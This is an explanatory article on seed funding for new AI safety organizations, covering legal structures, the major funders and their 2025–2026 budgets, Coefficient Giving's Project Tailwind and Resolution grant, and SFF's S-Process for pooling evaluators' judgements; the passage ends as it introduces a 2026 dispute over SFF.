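# Seed funding for new AI safety organizations

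## What first money is and who provides it

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Much of it happens in small independent organizations, including research groups, teams that test new models for dangerous behavior, policy institutes, training programs and, more recently, startups. These organizations rarely have anything to sell in their first year, so their founders need outside funding to pay salaries before they have results to show.

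First money is the first outside funding that lets founders work on a new organization, whether it comes as a grant, a donation or an investment. People in the field more often say "seed funding", a phrase from venture capital, but funders use it for money at different stages. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026, uses it for first money. Its Seed Grant pays for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project or organization, according to its *Grants* page. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest AI safety funder. Its call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, has a "pre-seed" stage before its "seed" stage, so a team with seed money from Coefficient may well be on its second grant. Apollo Research (2026), which tests frontier AI models, announced a seed round more than two years after its public launch.

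A career grant funds one person rather than an organization. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* support people who move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. Recipients who find a full-time job return what is left, and BlueDot directs anyone who mainly wants to start an organization to a Seed Grant. A career grant is harder to distinguish from first money when the recipient spends the grant period finding an idea and a cofounder. A project grant to an established body, such as a university lab, is easier to distinguish because the recipient already has a payroll and a track record. A renewal goes to a team that the funder has already seen at work. It can come soon after the first grant. Coefficient Giving lets a team apply for seed funding within three months of getting its pre-seed money, if an idea has gained traction.

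Money for individuals is easier to find than money for new organizations. EA Funds, which runs several pooled charitable funds, made that argument when it launched a new AI fund in August 2026, saying that the field has plenty of courses, fellowships and upskilling grants but much less support for starting an organization. EA Funds was promoting its own fund, but BlueDot's grantmaking fits the claim. BlueDot has so far awarded $5.3 million in 84 career grants and $1.5 million in 19 Seed Grants. Part of that gap is probably because the Seed Grants program is newer.

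### Legal forms: charity, sponsored project, company

A founder has to decide what legal body will receive the money, and the choice rules some funders in and others out.

A charity has no owners and must spend its money on its charitable purpose. In the US it needs tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which also lets donors deduct their gifts. Applying takes paperwork and time. Luthien, a nonprofit working on AI coding agents, was still waiting for the tax authority to rule on whether donors could deduct their gifts when it decided to become a company instead.

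Founders can avoid the wait for charitable status by working under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers money for their project. Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit that hosts a handful of outside teams, describes the division of labor in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. The sponsor holds the grants, pays the staff, keeps the books and files the tax returns, while the team does the research, raises the funding and manages its own people. Convergence charges about 7% of what the project spends, or about $14,000 on a budget of $200,000. Ashgro, another sponsor for AI safety projects, typically takes 5% to 10% of a project's revenue.

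A founder with little money may not qualify for a sponsor. Convergence wants projects that will spend at least $100,000 a year and have strong funding prospects, which shuts out a founder whose only backing is a $50,000 grant. Sponsors have reason to be selective, because a sponsor can lose its own tax exemption if it supervises a project too loosely and the project spends money on something non-charitable, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025).

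The same guide names two common models. Under Model A ("comprehensive"), the project becomes part of the sponsor, which employs the staff. Under Model C ("pre-approved grant relationship"), the project keeps its own legal entity, and the sponsor passes money to it as a grant. Either way, the donor gives to the sponsor. Before it became a company, Apollo Research asked supporters to give to the nonprofit Rethink Priorities and then send an email earmarking the gift. Rethink Priorities assigned the full amount to Apollo.

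A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the company must name a specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

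The duty is hard to enforce. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue over it, and shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, though in a listed company a $2 million stake may be enough. A board that makes an informed and disinterested decision meets the duty unless no person of sound judgment would approve of the decision. Directors are, however, clearly allowed to put the mission ahead of the sale price. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not maximize shareholder value, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

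### Which money can go where

A grant is money that the recipient does not have to repay or exchange for ownership. Grants usually go to charities and sponsored projects, but companies can get them too. Funders call grants to companies "non-dilutive" because the founders' share of the company stays the same. An investor, by contrast, gives a company money in return for part of it, either as shares or through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity). Under a SAFE, the investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells stock at a set price. Charities have no shares, so they cannot take equity investment.

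Donors can also give through a donor-advised fund (DAF), which is an account at a charity. They give the money irrevocably, take the tax deduction at once, and recommend grants later. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the charity then has legal control of the money, and the donor can only advise.

Under the United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023) provisions, a charity that runs a DAF owes a 20% tax on any payment from it to an individual. It owes the same tax on a payment to a company, unless the payment has a charitable purpose and the charity exercises "expenditure responsibility", which means checking and reporting on how the company spends the money. Payments to ordinary public charities are exempt. Anyone who recommends a grant and gets more than an incidental benefit from it owes 125% of that benefit. In practice, a DAF holder who wants to back a lone founder needs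 a charity in between, and Ashgro advertises access to DAF money as an advantage of having a sponsor.

Private foundations can invest in companies as well as give to charities. One route is the program-related investment. The IRS requires that its main purpose be charitable, that making money not be a significant purpose, and that it not aim to influence legislation or elections. One test is whether investors who care only about profit would be likely to invest on the same terms. A funder can also make a restricted grant, which the recipient may spend only on a named project. In one call for expressions of interest, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was open to such grants for projects inside for-profit companies.

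The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant recommendations for Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, and in 2026 also for Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. It accepts applications from charities, projects with a host or fiscal sponsor, and companies that have already incorporated and opened a bank account. A company may get a non-dilutive grant or an investment, case by case. Independent researchers without a sponsor are not eligible, although other funders pay individuals directly.

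The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2026) can recommend money to nonprofits in most countries. It can also recommend money to companies in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, but companies elsewhere must accept extra conditions, such as stricter commitments to open-source development. A founder in Berlin will therefore find it easier to seek SFF money for a nonprofit than for a company.

Some founders change their organization's legal form later, when they want money they could not take under the first one. Luthien joined Seldon Lab, a startup accelerator that admits only for-profits, and complained that grant cycles move slower than the market it wants to shape. Apollo left its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation in January 2026 because it expected more demand for its work than a nonprofit could serve. The venture firm 50Y led its seed round. The new company bought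 the intellectual property that Apollo had developed as a nonprofit project at a price set by an outside firm, so the nonprofit was paid for work that donors had funded. Apollo says it had told its philanthropic funders all along that it might make this switch.

### Who decides

It is more useful to sort funders by who picks the grantees than by whose money they spend, because the same few donors fund several of them. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main donors to Coefficient. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round and is one of the backers of a newer fund, Lightcone Commons.

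- Paid staff choose at Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Astralis Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, mostly by going out to find grantees or running occasional calls.
- Pooled evaluators choose at SFF and Lightcone Commons: several people each state how much they value each further dollar to each applicant, and software turns this into grants (SFF calls the method the S-Process).
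- A small fund's managers read applications and decide among themselves, as at BlueDot, the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin and the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which has one full-time employee.
- Individual regrantors get a budget from a donor or platform, such as Manifund, and grant it to others on their own judgement.
- Investors, from individual angels to venture funds and accelerators, back companies in return for a stake.
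- Owners of AI-company shares, such as current and former employees of the AI companies, give their own wealth away, directly or through a DAF.

Some funders fit more than one category. The OpenAI Foundation has paid staff, but its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. SFF gives around 40 trusted people their own budgets for quick grants, which is effectively regranting. Halcyon Futures, an incubator for new organizations, makes both grants and venture investments. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's staff say part of their job is to help create organizations they think should exist, in addition to choosing among existing ones.

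### How much they give

In 2017, a founder had few places to ask for seed funding. Open Philanthropy was one, and the Centre for Effective Altruism started the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) that year. Longview followed in 2018, and SFF and Macroscopic (then under another name) in 2019. By 2023, there were several specialized funders, including Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, set up AISTOF to fill urgent gaps. In August 2026, EA Funds replaced the LTFF with TAIF. Funders now expect to give more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026.

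The best single overview is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). These are its figures as of November 1, 2026. "General applications" means anyone can apply without waiting for a themed call.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | No, but open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
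| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | No |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AISTOF | about $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10M | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| TAIF (formerly LTFF) | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The increase is surely real, but many of the figures are estimates, and some of the largest are the least reliable. Coefficient's $1 billion is its allocation to catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI safety. Manifund extrapolated the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalizing in June. By November, the foundation had still not published a list of those grants. Longview's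 $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. SFF's figure is much more reliable because SFF publishes its recommendations grant by grant.

Some money is also counted twice. Money that Coefficient gives BlueDot and BlueDot then grants onwards appears in both funders' rows, as do AISTOF grants that pass through Manifund. Manifund thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture. That looks right for those two cases, since the BlueDot and Manifund rows total only $19 million.

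The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than the $160 million that Coefficient announced in July for a single grantee, Resolution. This comparison slightly understates how open Coefficient is to applicants, because its Project Tailwind is open to any founder with a plan to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The totals cover all AI safety giving, including very large grants to established groups such as Redwood Research, and Manifund does not list separately the amount for new organizations.

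## Foundations with professional grantmakers: Coefficient Giving and others

Manifund expects about nine-tenths of funders' 2026 giving to come from the six funders whose paid staff choose the grantees. Coefficient Giving alone accounts for more than half. These staff usually contact potential grantees first, so a founder they have never heard of has few ways to be considered.

Coefficient grew out of Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna started in 2011. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that they worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to build a separate staff, whose research and recommendations any donor could use, instead of hiring grantmakers at the foundation. By May 2026 that staff was also advising dozens of other AI safety funders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* by Luke Muehlhauser (2026), who runs Coefficient's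 AI governance and policy team.

### From first conversation to payment

Some of Coefficient's AI grants begin with a proposal, which the employee handling the grant (the "grant investigator") often reshapes. Others renew an earlier grant. The rest begin when Coefficient's staff decide that a particular organization should exist and look for someone to found it.

Muehlhauser (2025) calls this last approach "active grantmaking" in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. Staff work out what a project should do, headhunt a founder, and persuade them to take the money, adapting the project to their strengths and views. Staff do this because they never receive good applications for most of the work they want done. In 2026, Muehlhauser's team closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up time for headhunting, as it came to expect powerful AI sooner.

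Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the standard process before the latest speed-up. The investigator talks to the founder, then writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. This "strong interest" stage dates from the organization's early years. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner explained that Open Philanthropy did not want people to spend weeks making the case for a grant it was never likely to make.

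If the senior colleague agrees, the investigator begins the full investigation, asking what the founder wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what the founder would do with a larger or smaller grant. This typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the founder's time. Complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* allowed some teams to pay applicants for their time if a long investigation ended in a refusal, generally up to $2,500 for the first 2 to 10 hours and up to $250 for each hour after that.

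The investigator then sends a fuller write-up to their manager and senior leadership, who usually decide within a week or two. Coefficient calls a yes at this point "conditional approval", because the company that employs most of its staff generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends them to another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a charity that runs donor-advised funds, and that body does its own legal checks. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request.

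A founder can treat conditional approval as a yes, but can't use the grant to pay salaries until the money arrives. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for individuals and for US nonprofits other than universities, and 40 days for their counterparts abroad. Open Philanthropy warned at the time that especially complicated grants could take three to six months or more at this stage.

After payment, the investigator typically checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. Most grantees do not have to write formal reports, though the law sometimes requires them from individuals, companies and foreign organizations. What the investigator learns informs the decision on whether to renew the grant.

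The process has long had shortcuts. Applicants who come through an open call may skip the strong-interest stage, and certain senior staff have small budgets they can spend without the usual approvals. Toner describes an early rule for how far to trust each program officer, the person in charge of grants in one field. Senior staff had to agree with the case for at least half of the officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% needed little more than a check that the grant would not create risks for Open Philanthropy.

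### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building the community) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed another $352 million. It expects its total for 2026 to be about as much as it gave to all causes in 2025, including global health and farm animal welfare, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

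These figures do not match Coefficient's public grants database, the source of Manifund's $409 million figure for 2025. The database covers a somewhat different set of grants and leaves some out. In November 2026 it was missing the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has ever made, so a founder who uses it to learn what Coefficient funds will get an incomplete picture.

Coefficient also shortened its investigations and dropped some steps altogether, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Staff recently approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Grants have also grown. Of all the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made on global catastrophic risks, more than half date from 2026.

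Coefficient gives two main reasons for moving quickly. Its staff think that AI that could transform society may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors, and organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use a lot of money well. On that view, a dollar given to a new organization today is worth more than one given in two years.

Some of Coefficient's new funding goes to existing grantees. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Staff can distribute money quickly through renewals like these because they already know the people.

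### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, its first public call for founders, on September 9, 2026. In *About Project Tailwind*, it asks for "philanthropic founders", meaning entrepreneurs who care more about solving a big problem than making a big profit, and who will build things that markets won't supply on their own.

Coefficient Giving is especially interested in founders with backgrounds such as machine learning research, building security-critical systems, auditing, starting or scaling organizations, or a record of spotting talent, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders. Any one of these is enough, and several don't involve earlier work in AI safety. Staff at the leading AI companies are an obvious target, since Coefficient thinks many could do more good by starting something of their own.

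Tailwind comes with a list of initiatives that Coefficient would like somebody to start, but founders can pitch ideas that are not on it. Muehlhauser's posts from the year before the launch give a sense of what its staff thought was missing:

- a credible scorecard that rates AI companies
- software that helps AI companies detect and block the theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model)
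- technology for verifying that countries are keeping to an AI treaty
- better systems for tracking and reporting AI incidents
- policy work in important countries that the field has neglected

Coefficient is also looking for founders. It has set up a program of talent scouts, offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder, and is doing more direct outreach. Other organizations are helping it host pitch days and workshops.

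A founder starts by submitting an expression of interest. Coefficient then invites promising candidates to send a proposal that covers their track record, abilities and plans. The next step is a short pitch meeting, and especially strong candidates can go straight to it. Coefficient aims to decide quickly after the meeting and pay soon afterwards. Funding ranges from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

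It is open to funding public benefit corporations but does not expect to fund other for-profits. With the founder's consent, it can refer a promising company to investors who care about safety. By default, it donates the shares it gets from its investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, Manifund reports.

The weak point is that Coefficient does not expect to reply to every submission. It automatically filters out those with no direct link to catastrophic risks from AI and those its systems flag as AI-generated, and it may close the call if too many arrive. These rules are understandable for a small team that can't predict demand, but a founder who hears nothing can't tell whether a grantmaker read the idea and disliked it or software wrongly flagged the text as AI-generated. Founders would be unwise to wait for an answer before applying elsewhere.

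Coefficient also tries to dissuade some people from founding a new organization. It strongly recommends first speaking to anyone who may already be working on the problem, and it will consider proposals for new teams inside existing organizations. This advice is sensible because a team inside an established organization can rely on people who already know how to run payroll and hire.

### Resolution: $160 million at the start

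The grant missing from the database went to Resolution (formerly called Sequent), a nonprofit led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution was founded in June 2026 and announced the grant a month later. *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (Pirate Wires, 2026) quotes Berger calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" and puts it at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when OpenAI launched as a nonprofit. The grant is also almost as much as Coefficient committed to all technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024.

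Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the organization wants to use the money to do rigorous alignment work at closer to the pace of AI companies, which are building more powerful systems with large budgets and fast feedback. Much of the most rigorous alignment work now happens at academic speed or in small nonprofits. Resolution plans to bring many strong researchers together and use AI systems to automate part of the theoretical work, which its founders think has only recently become possible.

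Resolution's plan is expensive. It needs computing power for experiments and for the AI systems that help with the theory, and it pays salaries well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it can't match the shares that AI companies offer. Because the plan depends on scale, a founder with $200,000 could not test a small version of it.

The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, whereas Coefficient's older guidance would have suggested four to six months for a grant this complex. Coefficient kept some protection by making $52 million, about a third of the money, depend on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The other $108 million is the base grant. Neither condition is based on the quality of the research, which would be hard to write into a grant agreement.

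Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from a mix of sources once it can show results. It will set aside a small part of the base grant to fund other people's alignment research and shared infrastructure.

It is far too early to tell from results whether this was a good use of $160 million. The same money would cover 80 grants of $2 million, the most that Tailwind offers a team at its earliest stage. But Coefficient would have to find 80 founders worth backing and spend staff time on each, and it says it lacks staff time. One very large grant to a researcher whom the staff trust therefore looks more attractive to Coefficient than it would to a funder with plenty of grantmakers.

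### Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis

The other large staffed funders are even harder to approach. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises major donors, designing a giving strategy for each and recommending grants, but it also runs its own funds. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. Longview occasionally runs a call for proposals, but had none open in November 2026. Otherwise its staff find grantees through their own research, so a founder is most likely to reach them through someone they already listen to. BlueDot offers to introduce its Seed Grant recipients to both Longview and Coefficient.

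Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit with narrower interests. Within AI safety, it focuses on preventing misuse, on the welfare of AI systems, and on cooperation between advanced AI systems. It makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million and also invests in companies. Founders can email it a proposal, but it does not answer most of them.

The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, focuses on Europe and Asia, including China. It pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them major AI companies or their employees. In its first 18 months, it gave more than $30 million to more than 15 grantees, or very roughly $2 million each. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. It does not take unsolicited requests.

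These two did briefly accept proposals in autumn 2026. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call run in collaboration with Macroscopic, invited proposals on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safer. The funders expected to give about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The first application was meant to take under an hour, with a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight. The call closed on October 23. If the theme fits, a themed call like this is probably an unknown founder's best chance of getting a staffed funder to read a proposal.

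The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences offer new organizations less, at least for now. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named only three people on the team that handles its AI safety grants, and it does not offer a way to apply. Schmidt Sciences focuses on academic research. It ran three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and had not announced any winners by November.

### The case for paid staff

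The main argument for professional grantmakers is that they know more than the donor. Coefficient Giving's *Projects, People and Processes* observes that in large philanthropy, very few people often give away a great deal of money. These donors usually know much less about a field than their program officers do, and the program officers know less than the organizations they are assessing. If the donor insists on judging every grant, the person with the least context decides.

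Toner adds that a funder can make more sophisticated decisions when only a few people need to understand each one. A committee tends to want evidence that all its members can check, and a new organization has hardly any. One informed grantmaker can back a founder based on conversations and knowledge of the field.

Full-time staff also gain knowledge that a part-time evaluator would struggle to match. Muehlhauser says Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and that its staff have special access to private information about how grantees are doing. Because they check in during the grant, they already know a good deal about a young organization when it asks for more money. A small fund's managers also probably couldn't handle a grant as large as Resolution's.

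This case comes mostly from Coefficient's own people, and the recent changes weaken one part of it. If the advantage of paid staff is careful investigation, shorter investigations with fewer reviewers remove some of that advantage. Toner argued, long before the speed-up, that a trusted investigator needs less checking. That is reasonable for an investigator with a long record, but Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million, which leaves little time to earn that trust.

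### Staff time, networks and the funder's ideas

Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. According to Muehlhauser, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means that millions of dollars go unspent for another year. The shortage of staff time affects new organizations more than others, because finding a founder and helping to design the project take much more work per dollar than renewing a grant.

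A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2026 post, who has sometimes recommended grants for SFF, found this hard to believe. The commenter pointed out that SFF hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to organizations that seem good and short of money. They argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm and should stop. They also named five established organizations that they said could each use another $10 million.

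Muehlhauser replied that some organizations want money from other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient, and that others could use more money well, but not as well as Coefficient's other funding options. He said some had received a grant too recently to be reconsidered, or were waiting for staff to review them. He added that most of his team's new hires would work on strategy and on finding founders, whereas SFF, as far as he knew, almost entirely responds to applications.

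The reply is convincing about founders, since nobody can headhunt one and design an organization in a few weeks of part-time work. It is weaker on the five organizations, because temporary evaluators could help shorten a queue for renewals. Coefficient's later changes also suggest that its own procedures were part of the bottleneck. It has since handed its career grants program to BlueDot, with funding to run it, which relieves its staff of many small decisions.

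Another complaint is that staff who look for founders will look among people they know. Muehlhauser said that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university and gave four colleagues as examples. Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Four people are a small sample, but if grantmakers come from a few universities, the founders they think of may too.

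Coefficient has rules against favoritism. When an investigator had ties to an applicant, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's former name) required steps ranging from telling the other approvers to bringing in an independent reviewer or stepping aside. These rules don't help a founder in, say, Nairobi whom no grantmaker has met. Tailwind's public form might help such a founder, but its scouts and referral bounties could just as easily bring in more friends of friends.

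When the largest funder publishes a list of organizations it wants, it also influences whose ideas get funded. Ambitious people will shape their plans to fit the list, and the funder's staff can be wrong about what the field needs. A third commenter cited Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI, which they said looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

Coefficient says it wants founders with strong opinions of their own. Toner wrote that Open Philanthropy did not want to worry too much about whether an idea looked strong if the person or organization behind it was strong enough. But Tailwind's filters remove anything without a direct link to catastrophic risk from AI, and the staff still decide which unusual ideas are promising. A founder who disagrees with them about what makes AI dangerous will have to persuade them or find a funder who already shares the founder's view.

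## Pooling evaluators' judgements: the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

SFF and Lightcone Commons each ask several outside evaluators for their opinions, and a founder can get money by convincing just one of them, as long as a funder trusts that person. This gives a chance to unusual projects that a single team of grantmakers might reject. Both use the S-Process, whose "S" stands for "simulation". According to *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka's post launching the platform, SFF and an earlier program, Lightspeed Grants, have distributed more than $100 million through the S-Process. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the platform.

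### From application to grant

A founder applying to SFF fills in one long form, which also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant (a quick grant from one trusted person). Only applicants who get a Speculation Grant are guaranteed a place in the round. Evaluators can add applications that didn't get one, but SFF says more than 95% of the applications in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. In practice, a founder has to persuade one person before the round begins and at least one more during it.

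SFF calls its evaluators "recommenders". They change from round to round, and most have other jobs. The twelve in 2025 included the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2026, recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals and form an opinion on at least 50. They divided up the proposals they wanted to investigate more closely.

For each proposal they evaluate, recommenders write a note and draw a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do depending on how much money the applicant already has. The curve usually falls. For example, the first $100,000 might pay a founder's salary, and the tenth $100,000 might pay for a nicer office.

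Suppose a recommender thinks each dollar of the first $100,000 for project P is worth 10 points, and each dollar of the next $200,000 is worth 4. For project Q, each dollar of the first $100,000 is worth 7 points, and each dollar after that is worth 3. If this recommender has $250,000 to direct, the software allocates each dollar to the project where it is worth the most points. It gives P $100,000, then Q $100,000, and then P the last $50,000, for a total of $150,000 to P.

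More generally, let v(x) be the value a recommender assigns to the next dollar for an applicant who already has x dollars. The software looks for a set of grants that uses up the budget and leaves v(x) about equal for every funded applicant. No unfunded applicant should have a higher value for its first dollar, since the recommender would then see more value in moving a dollar to that applicant.

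Drawing curves takes more work than writing down a grant size, but recommenders do not know how much money they will direct until the end of the round, and the curves can be used to calculate grants for any budget. They also let everyone see how the grants would change if the funder trusted different people, which is what "simulation" in the name refers to.

Recommenders then read each other's notes, meet to discuss the proposals, and revise their curves. Meanwhile, the funder draws a curve for each recommender, showing how valuable it would be to let that person direct another dollar. The software combines the two sets of curves and calculates the grants. In 2025, Tallinn could also make some final adjustments by hand.

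The results are only recommendations. Tallinn may not make a recommended grant if it proves too difficult or time-consuming to arrange, and details such as the fiscal sponsor can change after the recommendation. It is therefore safer for founders to wait for the money before making commitments such as signing a lease.

### Why one enthusiast can be enough

In a hypothetical case, three recommenders each direct $100,000. One rates the first $100,000 for an odd new project at 10 points a dollar, while the other two rate it at zero. All three rate a solid, familiar project at 6 points a dollar, and it could use the whole $300,000.

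The odd project's average score is 3.3, so a committee that funded the project with the highest average would give it nothing. Under the S-Process, the enthusiast's $100,000 goes to the odd project even if the two skeptics don't change their minds, and the other $200,000 goes to the familiar one.

SFF's 2025 results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Alongside the twelve people, SFF used a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator whose curves were the average of everyone's, and it directed $3.58 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants, 57 of which got nothing from the simulated evaluator. One of these went to MIRI, which still received $1.6 million in total, nearly all of it from a group of three recommenders.

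This doesn't prove that a vote would have rejected all 57. The simulated evaluator had only about a tenth of the money, so it ran out before reaching many projects it might otherwise have funded. SFF also publishes amounts by group of recommenders, not by person. Thirty grants got all their money from one group, but each group had three or six members, and the list doesn't show how many of them liked the project.

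In 2025, SFF had a Main Track with six recommenders, and a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track with three each. The two smaller tracks were for work on avoiding concentrations of power and on helping disempowered people, although recommenders often supported work outside their track's focus. SFF expected each of the smaller tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million.

The Freedom Track directed $14 million, almost as much as the Main Track's $15 million, while the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. This averaged about $4.7 million per Freedom recommender and $600,000 per Fairness recommender. An applicant with a devoted supporter in the Fairness Track could therefore hope for much less money than one with a devoted supporter in the Freedom Track. Applicants could not have known this when they applied, because Tallinn had not yet decided whom to trust.

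One drawback is that when a dozen people judge many proposals, somebody will overrate one, and the S-Process lets that person fund it. Averaging their judgements would cancel out some of these mistakes. The discussions are meant to catch them, but a confident recommender can hear every objection and still leave their curve unchanged.

Separate budgets also handle projects that could do harm poorly. If one recommender thinks a project is excellent and another thinks it's dangerous, the second can withhold their own share of the money, but to block the first recommender's share they have to persuade that colleague or the funder. This problem became important in 2026.

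### SFF's rounds have kept beating its estimates

SFF distributed $2 million in its first S-Process round, in late 2019. Its rounds have since grown much larger, and SFF has repeatedly underestimated their size. The table uses *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* for years through 2024, and SFF's round announcements for 2025 and 2026.

| Round | SFF's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | $8M | $10M |
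| First half of 2023 | $10M | $21M |
| Second half of 2023 | $9M–$21M | $21.29M |
| 2024 main round | $5M–$15M | $19.86M |
| 2024 round on AI hardware safeguards | $1M–$4M | $4.1M |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.33M |
| 2026 Main Round | $14M–$28M | $63.13M |

All seven totals are above the top of SFF's estimate. The late 2023 total includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants that Tallinn asked SFF to count, and would otherwise have been well within the estimated range. Even so, a founder who decides against a long application because SFF's published budget seems too small is probably making a mistake.

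The 2026 Main Round made 115 grants, compared with 88 in 2025, and the average grant rose from about $390,000 to about $549,000. Almost all of the growth in total funding came from one new donor, Moskovitz, who gave $29 million. The remaining amount, about $34 million, was nearly the same as Tallinn's round the year before.

The average SFF grant is larger than most applicants should expect. The median grant in 2025 was $240,500, and 21 grants were for $100,000 or less. Eight grants of more than $1 million made up about a third of the money, with the largest going to the AI Futures Project ($2.04 million), the AI Policy Institute ($1.64 million) and MIRI.

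*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of this for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity, with the rest spread over causes such as fertility, longevity and forecasting. Judging by their legal names, at least four recipients were companies, and together they received about $1.1 million. One of them, the accelerator Seldon Labs, received $53,000.

SFF's list doesn't give founding dates, so it is harder to say how much went to new organizations. Fiscal sponsorship offers a clue, since new projects often need a sponsor. Ashgro alone received money for eight projects on the list, sharing one of them with MIRI. But established groups also received money through other charities, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did through Founders Pledge. The list also includes many long-established recipients, such as RAND, Cornell and the University of Oxford. SFF is clearly willing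 to fund young organizations, but most of its money may well go to older ones.

Some projects can benefit from the round without getting Tallinn's money. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists extra recommendations for other donors, beyond what Tallinn had decided to give. This takes SFF very little extra work, because the recommenders have already drawn their curves and SFF only has to enter a larger budget into the software.

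SFF also opened three smaller "theme rounds" in 2026, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement. Each has its own recommenders and an expected budget of $2 million to $4 million, and SFF planned to announce all the results by the end of November. An AI safety founder would have to fit one of these themes to get funding, and the closest is probably human self-enhancement, which SFF presents partly as a way for people to keep pace with AI.

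### The 2026 dispute

In the summer of 2026, before SFF announced its grants, one of that year's recommenders published *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). The author liked the idea of the S-Process because, in their view, it lets several people with different perspectives each fund the best things they can find, without the funder giving anyone much power. But they thought SFF carried out the idea badly.

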